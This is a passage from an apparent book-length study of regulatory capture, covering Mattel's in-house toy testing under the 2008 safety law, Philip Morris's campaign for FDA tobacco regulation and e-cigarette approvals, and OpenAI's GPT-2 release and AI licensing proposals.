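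Mattel's point about distance has merit. An outside laboratory can test only the samples it gets, so its certificate doesn't cover the new paint if a subcontractor changes paint the following week. Someone beside the production line can check every batch. But Mattel's own plants made only about half of its Chinese production, and the subcontractors who used uncertified paint on the Barbie accessories and locomotives worked for other companies, so being close to Mattel's own production lines would not have helped in those cases.

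By law, other companies could also apply for firewalled status, but they needed an accredited laboratory to use it. In April 2010 the commission's staff recommended four more laboratories, two belonging to Mattel and one to MeadWestvaco, a paper and packaging company (CPSC (2010)). *CPSIA* (2010), the blog of Learning Resources, a smaller competitor, offered mock sympathy to "little Mattel", which had sales of $880 million in its last quarter and had been "suffering" with only seven laboratories.

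### What a test cost

William John Woods had made wooden toys in Maine for 35 years, finishing them with walnut oil and beeswax. He told The World (2013) that testing would cost $300 to $400 for each kind of toy and $30,000 a year. He sold about 2,000 toys a year, so testing would cost about $15 a toy. The total was high because each size and colour counted as a separate product. At those prices, $30,000 would pay for testing 75 to 100 versions, which means he sold an average of 20 to 27 of each.

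A toy made of several materials costs more to test. When the commission issued its detailed testing rule in 2011, the CPSC priced one round of tests for an imaginary toy with one metal part, two plastic parts and four colours of paint:

| Test | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in the metal part | 1 | $50 | $50 |
| Lead in the plastic parts | 2 | $6 | $12 |
| Phthalates in the plastic parts | 2 | $225 | $450 |
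| Lead in the paints | 4 | $13 | $52 |
| Other heavy metals in the paints | 4 | $125 | $500 |
| Rough handling and other mechanical tests | 1 | $50 | $50 |
| All tests | | | $1,114 |

One round of testing costs a craft maker who produces 300 of these toys $3.71 a toy, while a company that produces a million pays about a tenth of a cent. The commission thought one round would seldom be enough, and four would cost the craft maker nearly $15 a toy. A run of a million might need many more rounds, since more can go wrong, but even a hundred would cost only 11 cents a toy. Shipping, paperwork and the toys destroyed in testing could add 15 to 50 percent to the laboratory's bill.

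Fixed compliance costs ordinarily have this effect, and Mattel's exception explains very little of it. If Congress had made Mattel use outside laboratories for everything, Woods would still have owed $30,000. The exception gave Mattel more of an advantage over other large toymakers. In the commission's example, a large company selling a thousand different toys, 100,000 of each, would spend 1.2 percent of its revenue on outside testing and the related paperwork, which is nearly a quarter of a typical profit.

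The commission's rule also let manufacturers wait up to three years between outside tests, instead of the usual one, if they also tested in their own accredited laboratory. The laboratory did not need firewalled status. The CPSC acknowledged that this would mostly help large manufacturers and might make small ones less competitive.

### The small makers' campaign

Craft makers learned about the law late. In November 2008 some of them formed the Handmade Toy Alliance, and by December crafters were warning of a "National Bankruptcy Day", as Make's *Consumer safety rules could drive crafters out* (2008) reported. A board member of the alliance, who made children's products at home in Connecticut, told Congress that she had applauded the idea of a toy safety law until she read the fine print (Handmade Toy Alliance). She said that her products were safe but that she could not afford to prove it.

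Somewhat larger companies struggled too. *New Standards, New Expenses* (Jones, 2008) describes one company that had to test the same product three times because it was selling to three retailers, and another that dropped products that were not worth the cost of testing.

The commission gave some relief by delaying compulsory outside testing for lead in materials other than paint, first until February 2010 and then for longer. It did not delay the tests for lead paint, small parts, cribs and pacifiers. It also exempted materials that contain no lead, such as wood, paper and most fabrics, which should have removed much of Woods's problem. Fay (2011), who made children's ponchos at home in Oregon, testified to a House committee in February 2011 on behalf of the alliance's 619 members.

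Congress amended the Act that August to define a "small batch manufacturer" as one with no more than $1 million in revenue from all consumer products in the previous year. The limit rises with inflation and was $1,480,296 for 2026, according to the commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The relief covers a product only if the company made no more than 7,500 units of it in the previous year. A large manufacturer cannot qualify by selling through a small importer, because both companies have to meet the limits.

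Small makers must still meet every safety standard. They have to register each year, issue a certificate for each product and put a tracking label on it (CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturers and Third Party Testing*). They must also still use an outside laboratory to check for:

- lead in paint
- lead in children's metal jewellery
- small parts
- hazards in pacifiers, cribs, pushchairs and other equipment for babies and toddlers

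For other hazards, including phthalates and lead in materials other than paint, they can test the product themselves, use a cheaper laboratory or rely on a supplier's written assurance.

For the commission's imaginary toy, this cut the cost of a round of tests from $1,114 to $102, or 34 cents a toy in a run of 300. The smallest company in the commission's example made ten kinds of toy, a thousand of each, and sold them for $4 apiece. The amendment reduced its yearly testing and paperwork costs from more than $46,000, on revenue of $40,000, to about $6,200, or 15.6 percent of revenue. If the same company could sell its toys for $50, as some craft makers can, the cost would be 1.9 percent of revenue.

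The amendment did not help a company with $4 million in revenue, which the commission expected to spend almost 12 percent of that revenue on testing. Like the mid-sized meat packers, companies of this size exceeded the exemption's limit but were too small to spread the cost.

The rules are also hard to follow. The commission now has an official to help small makers, as the alliance had asked, but a craft writer who spoke with that official for an hour still called the standards a "tangled maze" (While She Naps' *Safety testing for handmade toys*). The commission's staff reviewed the testing rules after ten years and recommended leaving them unchanged, according to Millar.

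### Who may test for lead paint

By September 2009 Mattel had gone almost two years without another lead recall, which is some evidence that it had fixed its paint supply, as Eckert had promised. It is no evidence that the firewalled laboratories worked, because the commission had only just approved them. It is also weak evidence that the Act worked, because outside testing for lead paint did not become compulsory until around the end of 2008, more than a year after Mattel tightened its own checks.

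Mattel had the privilege of testing its own toys, but they had to meet the same lead limits as Woods's. Passing a test was no defence if a toy turned out to break those limits. The commission could also withdraw a laboratory's accreditation if the company interfered with its results.

After 2011 small makers could also do some of their own checking, but not for lead paint. Mattel, which had imported 2 million toys with lead paint, could test for it in its own laboratories, while a craft maker with a clean record had to pay an outside laboratory. Each rule is defensible on its own, since Mattel had accredited laboratories and most craft makers did not. But a mistake at Mattel could affect hundreds of thousands of children, compared with a few thousand at most for a small maker.

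The commission could have answered most of the objection cheaply by having an independent laboratory retest a random sample of the toys that Mattel's laboratories had passed, and publishing any results that differed. Mattel was already sending some toys to outside laboratories, but the conditions for firewalled status did not require it to.

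## Philip Morris and the regulation of tobacco

While Mattel wanted an exception to a law that others had proposed, Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, spent most of the 2000s asking Congress to put its whole business under a federal regulator, the FDA. Nobody has made a safe cigarette, whereas a toy is safe without lead paint. Smoking was dangerous beyond reasonable doubt, and was killing an estimated 440,000 Americans a year.

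In August 1996 the FDA claimed the power to regulate nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as medical devices. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Within months of winning, Philip Morris was telling the public that it favoured regulation.

### What the company's papers show

Outsiders usually have to guess at a firm's motives, but they can read Philip Morris's internal documents because the tobacco companies had to release them under their 1998 settlement with 46 states. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) is based on about 3,000 of these documents, most from 2000 and 2001.

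They concluded that the company mainly wanted to repair its reputation. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the board that regulation was part of a plan to end Philip Morris's isolation and make the public see it as a normal, legitimate corporation. The plan also included renaming the parent company Altria. The settlement had committed the industry to paying the states $206 billion over 25 years. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, another study of the company's documents, attributes its change of tactics to legal losses and falling public opinion. In a company poll, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of Philip Morris fell from 50 to 35 percent when they learned that it supported FDA regulation.

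In public the company gave a different reason. Philip Morris told legislators in a letter that regulation would bring "greater stability and consistency to tobacco policy". It had tested such explanations on 12 focus groups, whose participants found business reasons more believable than moral ones. The company then made stability and predictability "core messages" in an internal memo. It may well have wanted predictability, but its use of focus groups shows that a firm can choose to admit self-interest because the admission sounds honest.

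Philip Morris also thought some regulation was inevitable, and it expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a future Democratic one.

Philip Morris would support regulation only if it kept its protection from lawsuits. A 1965 law prevented states from requiring their own warnings on cigarette packs, and courts had read it as blocking some claims for damages. When a senator's staff drafted a bill that would have repealed this protection, the company's chief lobbyist told them the company would do "everything in our power to kill this bill". When the Justice Department sued the industry for racketeering, Philip Morris cited its support for regulation as proof that it had reformed, but a federal judge ruled against the companies in 2006.

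The papers contain much less about competition. McDaniel and Malone report no plan to freeze market shares, although a well-advised company would avoid writing one down. The archive also held only 115 of the company's documents from 2003 and none from 2004, the year Philip Morris backed the bill that later became the basis for the Act.

The company did see a use for its competitors' anger. One of its lawyers told a congressman that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because it would keep the bill from looking pro-tobacco. Philip Morris therefore wanted legislators to take its rivals' protests as a sign that the bill was tough on the industry.

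### The "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

Philip Morris had about half of the American cigarette market, and Reynolds American, which made Camel, had a little over a quarter. Lorillard, a smaller rival, called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", according to CBS News. A Reynolds spokesman called it the most anti-competitive bill in decades (Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*).

Their main complaint was about advertising. If nobody can advertise, most smokers will probably keep buying their usual brand, which helps the market leader and hurts small brands that need to win smokers over. An analyst quoted by Oneindia (2007) said that Reynolds did not want to be "stuck at 10 per cent market share with Camel". CSP Daily News' *Obama Bound* reported that Lorillard also argued the bill would create "insurmountable barriers" to less harmful products.

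Philip Morris was willing to accept limits on advertising that children might see, but it wanted to keep using direct mail, events at adults-only venues and the internet to reach adults it had verified as smokers. Those exceptions would have been most valuable to Philip Morris, because it had the most customers.

The rivals were probably right that Philip Morris would gain from limits on advertising. But the advertising they wanted to keep could also attract new smokers, so a limit could help both public health and Marlboro. The limit's effect on market shares is hard to isolate because the 1998 settlement had already restricted cigarette advertising, and in 2015 Reynolds bought Lorillard, which changed the shares far more abruptly than an advertising rule could.

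### The health groups' bargain

In 2001 the main health charities criticised the bills that Philip Morris preferred. By 2004 the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association, the American Lung Association and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids were supporting the same bill as the company, an almost literal case of bootleggers and Baptists. The Congressional Research Service (2004) described that bill as the product of months of negotiation between the two sides. But the charities wrote to Philip Morris demanding that it stop calling itself their "partner".

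Their case for accepting the company's support was practical. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Testimony Before Senate HELP Committee in Support of FDA Regulation* stressed that, after the Supreme Court's ruling, only Congress could give the FDA authority over tobacco. Without a bill that could pass, cigarettes would have no federal regulation at all. The supporters argued that they should judge the bill by whether it would save lives, whoever else favoured it. *Thank You for Regulating* (2014), a critical law-review article, reports that the Lung Association's chief lobbyist was cynical at first but came to believe that the company had changed its aims.

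Other tobacco opponents thought the charities had made a bad deal. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing* claimed that the bill contained many, and probably most, of the measures the company wanted. It also pointed out that Philip Morris had concluded in a 1996 planning exercise, "Project Sunrise", that it needed to divide its opponents, as the bill was now doing. Malone warned that an official regulator might make cigarettes seem safer. In Philip Morris's research, 63 percent of people agreed that FDA regulation would lead the public to believe cigarettes can be safe (UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005)). The bill's supporters answered this with a clause forbidding companies to advertise their products as FDA approved.

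The charities' position looks stronger if you compare the company's 2001 demands with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which became law in June 2009. Philip Morris had wanted text warnings on a quarter of the pack, but the Act called for text and pictures on half of the front and back. The company wanted to keep words such as "light", which the Act banned. It also wanted the FDA to judge a reduced-risk cigarette by its benefit to the individual smoker, while the Act requires a benefit to the whole population, including people who might start smoking because of the product.

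Philip Morris did keep one valuable protection. The FDA can order companies to reduce the nicotine in cigarettes, but it cannot order them to remove all of it, and it cannot ban cigarettes as a class.

Carpenter and Moss require evidence of intent to establish capture, and Philip Morris's intent is unusually well documented. But the law that passed was tougher than the company's own draft, and much tougher than having no federal regulator, so for cigarettes this is at most weak capture. The case for stronger capture depends on how the Act affected new products.

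### The February 2007 date

Under the Act, a tobacco product is "new" if it was not on sale in the United States on 15 February 2007, or if the manufacturer has changed it since. Only new products need the FDA's permission, as the FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders* confirms, so Marlboro, Camel and Newport could stay on the market without passing any test.

A new product has two main routes to the market, which FDA's *Tobacco Regulation Activities* sets out:

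1. **Substantial equivalence.** The company compares its product with one that was on sale in February 2007, or with one that the FDA has already found equivalent. It must show that the two have the same characteristics, or that the differences raise no different questions of public health.
2. **Premarket application.** The company must show that selling the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the chance that existing users will quit against the chance that other people will start.

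There is also a shortcut for minor changes to additives. A new cigarette can usually take one of the easier routes because it resembles an old one. E-cigarettes, which heat a nicotine liquid into a vapour without burning tobacco, had barely reached the United States by February 2007, so their makers had nothing suitable to compare them with and had to file premarket applications. In the year to September 2025 the FDA received 24,766 of these applications for e-cigarettes and none for cigarettes. It allowed 47 cigarettes by the easier routes and turned down 653.

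No ordinary cigarette could plausibly pass the second test. Congress had good reason to exempt existing ones, since a ban would have driven tens of millions of addicted smokers to a black market. But that does not explain why a less harmful product should face a harder test than a slightly altered Marlboro. The exemption also covered rival brands such as Camel and Newport, so its main effect was to protect established cigarettes from newcomers. Philip Morris gained the most because it sold the most.

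The FDA first estimated that a premarket application would cost about $333,000 for each e-cigarette product, according to the Tax Foundation's *FDA Tobacco Regulation Reform*. Each flavour and strength counts as a separate product, so a small company selling ten flavours in three strengths would spend about $10 million if it could not share studies between them. The $333,000 comes to about $33 a unit for a refill that sells 10,000 units and about 3 cents a unit for one that sells 10 million.

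### Twenty-six million applications

The Act at first covered only cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco. In 2016 the FDA extended it to nearly all other tobacco products, including e-cigarettes, but kept the February 2007 date. The agency let existing e-cigarettes remain on sale while their makers prepared applications, and in 2017 it put off the deadline to 2022. A federal court in Maryland struck down that delay, and the deadline became 9 September 2020.

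The FDA's *PMTA Metrics for Acceptance, Filing and Review/Action Phases* (2026) records what happened to e-cigarette applications over five years. The agency warns that the figures may be off by up to 10 percent.

| Stage, October 2019 to September 2024 | E-cigarette products |
|---|---|
| Applications received | 26.6 million |
| Not accepted, for example because of missing forms | 19.6 million |
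| Accepted but too incomplete for a full review | 5.2 million |
| Denied | 1.3 million |
| Authorised | 34 |

The number of applications to the FDA means very little, though the agency's critics like to contrast the millions of applications with the few dozen approvals. A single company applied for more than 17 million products at once. Proper applications, at $333,000 each, would have cost it over $5 trillion. The 34 authorisations are more informative, because so few companies got them.

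Reynolds's vaping company holds 16 of the 34 e-cigarettes that the FDA had authorised by September 2024, according to a list from HHS (2026), the FDA's parent department. The rest belong to NJOY, which Altria owns, and to Logic, a subsidiary of Japan Tobacco, so cigarette companies now own all 34. NJOY was independent when it won its first authorisations in 2022, and Altria bought it the following year. An incumbent that fails to develop a successful new product can buy a company whose products the FDA has already authorised.

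Philip Morris asked for a regulator that would suit a cigarette company, and the date in the resulting law later gave cigarette companies an advantage in the e-cigarette market. The company cannot have planned this in 2001, before e-cigarettes had reached American shops.

The FDA has since authorised products from two companies that do not make cigarettes. Juul received permission in July 2025. Glas, which CSP Daily News' *FDA grants marketing orders for Glas Inc. vaping products* describes as an independent company, received it later. By May 2026 Americans could lawfully buy 45 e-cigarette products, according to HealthDay's *FDA Authorizes Fruit-Flavored Vapes for Adults* (2026). That total counts devices and refills separately, so there are far fewer brands.

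### The fight over flavours

The FDA had a serious reason to be strict. As many as 2.55 million young people used e-cigarettes in 2022, and the agency believed that sweet flavours were a large part of the attraction, so it refused flavoured products unless the company could show that they helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did. It looked for evidence from a randomised trial, from a study that followed the same smokers over time, or from something equally reliable.

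Small companies complained that the FDA had changed its position on new long-term studies, which its earlier guidance had suggested they would probably not need. The Fifth Circuit appeals court agreed with them in 2024, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision in April 2025, ruling that the agency had not unlawfully changed its position.

The Supreme Court left open whether the FDA should have consulted the public before adopting this standard. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* that the agency should have. The court threw out refusals for a group of small manufacturers and sent their cases back to the FDA for reconsideration, but the companies still have no permission to sell.

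In May 2026 the FDA authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes for the first time, approving mango and blueberry refills from Glas. An agency memo published afterwards found that fruit-flavoured products were not significantly better than tobacco-flavoured ones, according to ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026). The FDA had rejected applications from many small companies on the basis of the same comparison.

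### Altria sues, and others ignore the law

In September 2026 two Altria subsidiaries, NJOY and the nicotine-pouch maker Helix, sued the FDA over its review process. The Act gives the agency 180 days to decide on an application. Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026) says that the two companies' successful applications took between 361 and 1,564 days, and that some of Helix's had been pending for more than six years. This is a litigant's account, but government auditors had also found long delays. The FDA took at least 483 days to review each of the first 15 e-cigarette products to succeed, not counting the preliminary stages.

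The lawsuit counts against the view that Philip Morris simply got the regulator it wanted, because its parent company now spends years waiting in the same queue as its competitors. But the remedy the companies request would favor them. They want the court to strike down the FDA's 2021 rule on applications, which would help everyone, and also to stop the agency from enforcing premarket review against Helix and NJOY products that have waited more than 180 days. A small competitor with an equally old application would not get that second protection unless it sued too.

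Altria's companies also complain about competitors, many of them Chinese manufacturers, whose e-cigarettes reach American shops without their ever applying for FDA permission. When the FDA cracked down on sweet-flavoured cartridges in 2020, many young people switched to disposable devices, such as Elf Bar, that came in the same flavours. In the year to September 2025, officials seized more than 6.5 million unauthorised e-cigarettes in two operations at American ports. They were worth well over $100 million, and almost all came from China.

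The size of the illegal market weakens both the argument that the Act gave incumbents a captive market and the argument that it protects the public. Companies that obey the law bear the cost of an application, while unexamined products are often the ones that appeal most to teenagers. Enforcement has been slow to catch up. The FDA turned away 100 tobacco products at the border in fiscal 2023, 1,600 in 2024 and more than 9,000 in 2025.

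The agency now accepts that it needs to change the process. In May 2026 it issued guidance on which unauthorised products it would pursue first, and Helix and NJOY asked it not to pursue some of their pending products. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) reported that the agency announced in September that it was reconsidering its approach to applications. Authorisations have also become more frequent. FDA's *CTP Newsroom* (2026) lists a new Juul device in August and 24 of Reynolds's Velo nicotine pouches in October.

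### Smoking since the Act

In federal health surveys, about 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, 25 percent in 1997, 21 percent in 2009 and under 12 percent in 2022. The FDA put the number of American smokers in 2026 at more than 25 million, or roughly one adult in ten.

Smoking therefore fell faster after the Act than in the dozen years before it, but several other policies also contributed. The federal cigarette tax rose by 62 cents a pack in April 2009, two months before the Act became law. States also raised their own taxes and banned smoking in more public places. These changes overlapped, so the national figures cannot show how much of the decline was due to the Act.

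Many smokers also switched to e-cigarettes. A 2026 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found strong evidence that e-cigarettes help more people quit for at least six months than nicotine patches or gum do, though their long-term harms are less clear. *Making It Easier to Leave Cigarettes Behind* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites this finding to argue for a faster process. E-cigarettes became popular before the FDA extended the Act to them in 2016. If they contributed much to the fall in smoking, some of the credit belongs to products that the Act would probably have kept off the market if it had covered them from the start.

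## OpenAI: from a withheld model to a proposed licence, 2019 to 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, warned that its language model GPT-2 might be dangerous. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore write. GPT-2 had not yet hurt anyone when OpenAI gave this warning, whereas Philip Morris asked for regulation after decades of evidence that its cigarettes killed people.

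### The model OpenAI kept back

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could continue an opening sentence for several coherent paragraphs. About half its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, but it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

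OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), warned that people might use language models to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam and abuse in bulk. The company therefore published only a much smaller version of its model, although AI researchers normally shared theirs.

OpenAI suggested that governments monitor the technology more closely and that politicians might consider penalties for misusing it. Its position was not yet self-exempting, because it did not ask for a law to restrict other developers. The company kept a model that it withheld from others, but it acknowledged that some researchers could build their own, and said of its decision to withhold the model that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

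Many researchers thought the warning was a way to get attention. François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for AI, was among those who called it a fearmongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chip company Nvidia, argued that keeping the model private would hurt students and academics with few resources but would hardly stop a malicious group from copying it. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the academic reaction as largely negative. People who worked on AI policy were much more favourable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

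A critique carried by Zeus News accepted that OpenAI might be sincerely worried, but noted that it had a history of using its blog to publicise immature work. The critique also called GPT-2 ordinary progress that any of dozens of laboratories might have made within a month or two. That estimate was only slightly too confident. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model. Some of them also chose to release their versions in stages, and an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, decided not to publish a copy after talking to OpenAI. Withholding GPT-2 therefore gained a few months at most, but it persuaded some other people to be careful.

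OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November 2019. It said then that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat. Its partners had shown that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and people in a Cornell survey rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility.

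OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of GPT-2's text, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, then among 10,000 articles, 100 of them written by GPT-2, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495.

The lack of known misuse is weak evidence for either side. The staged release may have helped, GPT-2 may have written too poorly to be worth misusing, or nobody may have noticed the misuse. The general fear was still reasonable. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its much better later models, though none had gained much of an audience.

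GPT-2 now looks tiny. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, spent about three hours and $73 training a model that beat it on a standard set of tests. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the original cost about $43,000 to train.

In 2020 OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, over the internet instead of publishing the model's parameters. Its safety argument and its business interest now favoured the same policy, since a company that controls access can block spammers and charge everyone else. It did not release another open-weight language model, one whose parameters anyone can download and alter, until August 2025.

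### A licence for future models

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made OpenAI famous. In May 2023 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported that he proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. Under his proposal, developers would also have to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves onto other computers, and submit to independent audits.

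*Senate Hearing 118-037*, the official record, shows that the senators welcomed this. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, hoped that other companies would follow the example of OpenAI and IBM, which had also sent a witness. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted independent scientists to examine new systems before release, as in a clinical trial. When Altman answered a question about fears by talking about jobs, Marcus pressed for a fuller answer. Altman then said that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

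Six days later OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a plan for AI far more capable than people in most fields. It called for an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, with the power to inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict the systems' use. It also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI's abilities grew each year, an idea raised again in autumn 2026.

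The plan would leave companies and open-source projects free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. This weakens the accusation that OpenAI wanted to crush small competitors, because most of them would have been exempt. But the threshold was far above anything OpenAI was selling, so the company could call for strict regulation without accepting any new duty for ChatGPT. It thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objected that thresholds of this kind left out products already on sale.

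OpenAI justified continuing to build by arguing that superintelligence would do enormous good and would be extremely difficult to stop. Even a global surveillance regime might fail, the company wrote, because costs were falling and more developers were joining in. Yet it also hoped that an authority could find large projects by tracking their computers and electricity use. If inspectors can find every large project this way, they could use the same method to enforce a ban. OpenAI could answer that a developer has less reason to hide from an inspector than from a ban, but that makes a ban harder to enforce, not impossible.

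### How the licence would work

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) gave the most detailed version of the proposal. Of its 24 authors, four listed OpenAI among their affiliations, two listed Google DeepMind and one listed Microsoft. Most of the others worked at universities and research institutes. Not all of them endorsed every claim.

"Frontier AI Regulation" dealt with frontier models, the most capable of their time, which might turn out to have abilities that seriously threaten public safety, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers cannot reliably predict such abilities before training, or prevent all misuse afterwards. Models also spread quickly. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the parameters on public websites within a week.

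Under the proposal, a developer would have to follow safety standards along these lines:

1. Test the model for dangerous abilities, and check how reliably it does what its developer and users intend.
2. Let outside experts examine it, with enough time and access to do so properly.
3. Decide from the results whether to release it freely, release it with safeguards or keep it back.
4. Repeat a lighter version of the tests after release, perhaps every three months, because users may discover new abilities.

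Anderljung and colleagues considered several ways to enforce these standards, including fines. A licence is stricter because the government checks before harm occurs. Under one kind, a developer would need approval to release a model, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. Under another, it would need approval to develop the model at all, since someone could steal the model before its release, or the developer could use it internally. American law already has similar rules for experimental aircraft and some dangerous germs.

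They thought licensing would be excessive for the AI of 2023, and justified only if evidence pointed to large-scale harm that milder rules could not prevent. They also had no definition of a frontier model precise enough for a law, and did not say which agency should issue the licences.

The paper anticipates much of what its critics said. A licence "could have the effect of centralizing power" in the companies that held one, and the industry might capture regulators who knew less than it did. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help small developers comply, a waiting period before former regulators could work for the companies they had regulated, and powers to stop licensed companies from abusing a dominant position. These protections are sensible, but a legislature could easily pass a licensing law without them. In 1906, for example, Congress chose free inspection for meat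 packers but then did not fund enough inspectors for small plants.

### OpenAI in Brussels

While Altman was touring world capitals to call for regulation, the European Union was finishing the AI Act, a law that puts strict duties on "high risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) shows from official documents that the company had tried to weaken the Act.

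OpenAI had argued in 2022 that the law should not treat general-purpose systems as high risk in themselves. Its submission said "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though people could use it in risky ways, according to International Business Times. A European Commission source recalled that at one meeting the company worried about overregulation but did not say what good regulation would look like. Some of OpenAI's proposed amendments appeared in the text the European Parliament approved in June 2023, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*.

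OpenAI's argument was reasonable but incomplete. The same model can write a birthday poem or reject a job applicant, and only the second use needs strict control. But an employer who pays to use the model can neither see how OpenAI trained it nor repair it. If the law puts every duty on the employer, OpenAI has no legal duty to fix faults that the employer cannot.

The company replied that European policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022, and that the law had changed a great deal since then (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*). That was before ChatGPT and eight months before the Senate hearing, so OpenAI may have changed its mind. But in late May 2023 Altman said that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, and withdrew the remark within days. In both Washington and Brussels, however, OpenAI wanted strict rules for future systems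 and light ones for its current products.

OpenAI won only part of what it wanted. The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, does not treat every general-purpose model as high risk, but it imposes separate duties on them. The strictest apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold that the largest models already on sale exceeded.

### The open-source objection

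Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI research team and later invested in AI start-ups, said in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. He predicted that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI.

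Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Hinton had no product to protect, and neither did many of the academics who shared his concern. LeCun's employer, Meta, did, because it gave its models away and a rule against doing so would have hurt it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture that suit the accuser, and cite LeCun's as an example. Doubt about his sincerity is a reason to check the accusation, but does not refute it.

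Howard, whom Anderljung and colleagues thank for comments on their paper, made a more careful case in July 2023. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If the law demanded that guarantee, developers could comply only by keeping their models to themselves, concentrating power in the few companies that have one. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses. Other open-source developers added that outsiders find faults more easily when they can examine a model's inner workings.

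For these open-weight developers, the cost of a licence was a minor problem, since a $10 million licence would add only 1 percent to the cost of a billion-dollar training run. The bigger problem was that Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model quickly, which is impossible once people have downloaded it.

AT&T's ban on other companies' telephones applied whether or not they were harmful. A rule against releasing a dangerous model's parameters has a better justification, because the release cannot be undone. But its merit depends on the model being dangerous, and in 2023 even the supporters of licensing thought that no general-purpose model yet was. Open-source developers could reasonably ask for proof that a model was dangerous, from someone other than a competitor, before such a rule applied to them.

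### Seventeen interviews

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues asked experts how the industry was influencing American AI policy. They conducted 17 interviews with people in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. These were the channels that came up most often:

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would let China win |
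| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding research centres |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was trained |

Most of the experts worried that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said that AI developers' products were not yet profitable enough to be worth protecting, but that reason quickly became outdated. The other thought that regulatory barriers made no difference when a training run cost a billion dollars.

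A former congressional staff member best described a self-exempting position, saying that large companies might want the law to require what they already do. Their competitors would then have to reach the same level, while the large companies could avoid spending more. This resembles Heinz's campaign against benzoate.

The counts show which channels the experts considered important, but they don't measure how much any channel changed a law. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and they left out anyone then working for a company that built general-purpose models. They also showed each expert a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, and the list may have prompted some answers. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had already been captured, and there was little policy to capture, since no general-purpose AI law was yet in force.

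Still, their main worry fits Carpenter and Moss's view that industries now put more effort into weakening rules than into strengthening them. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. These companies soon had a chance to act on their public support in California.

### California's bill

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, along with some modified versions of these models if the modification cost more than $10 million. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, had taken about a fifth of that number of operations, so this threshold too left out a leading product already on sale.

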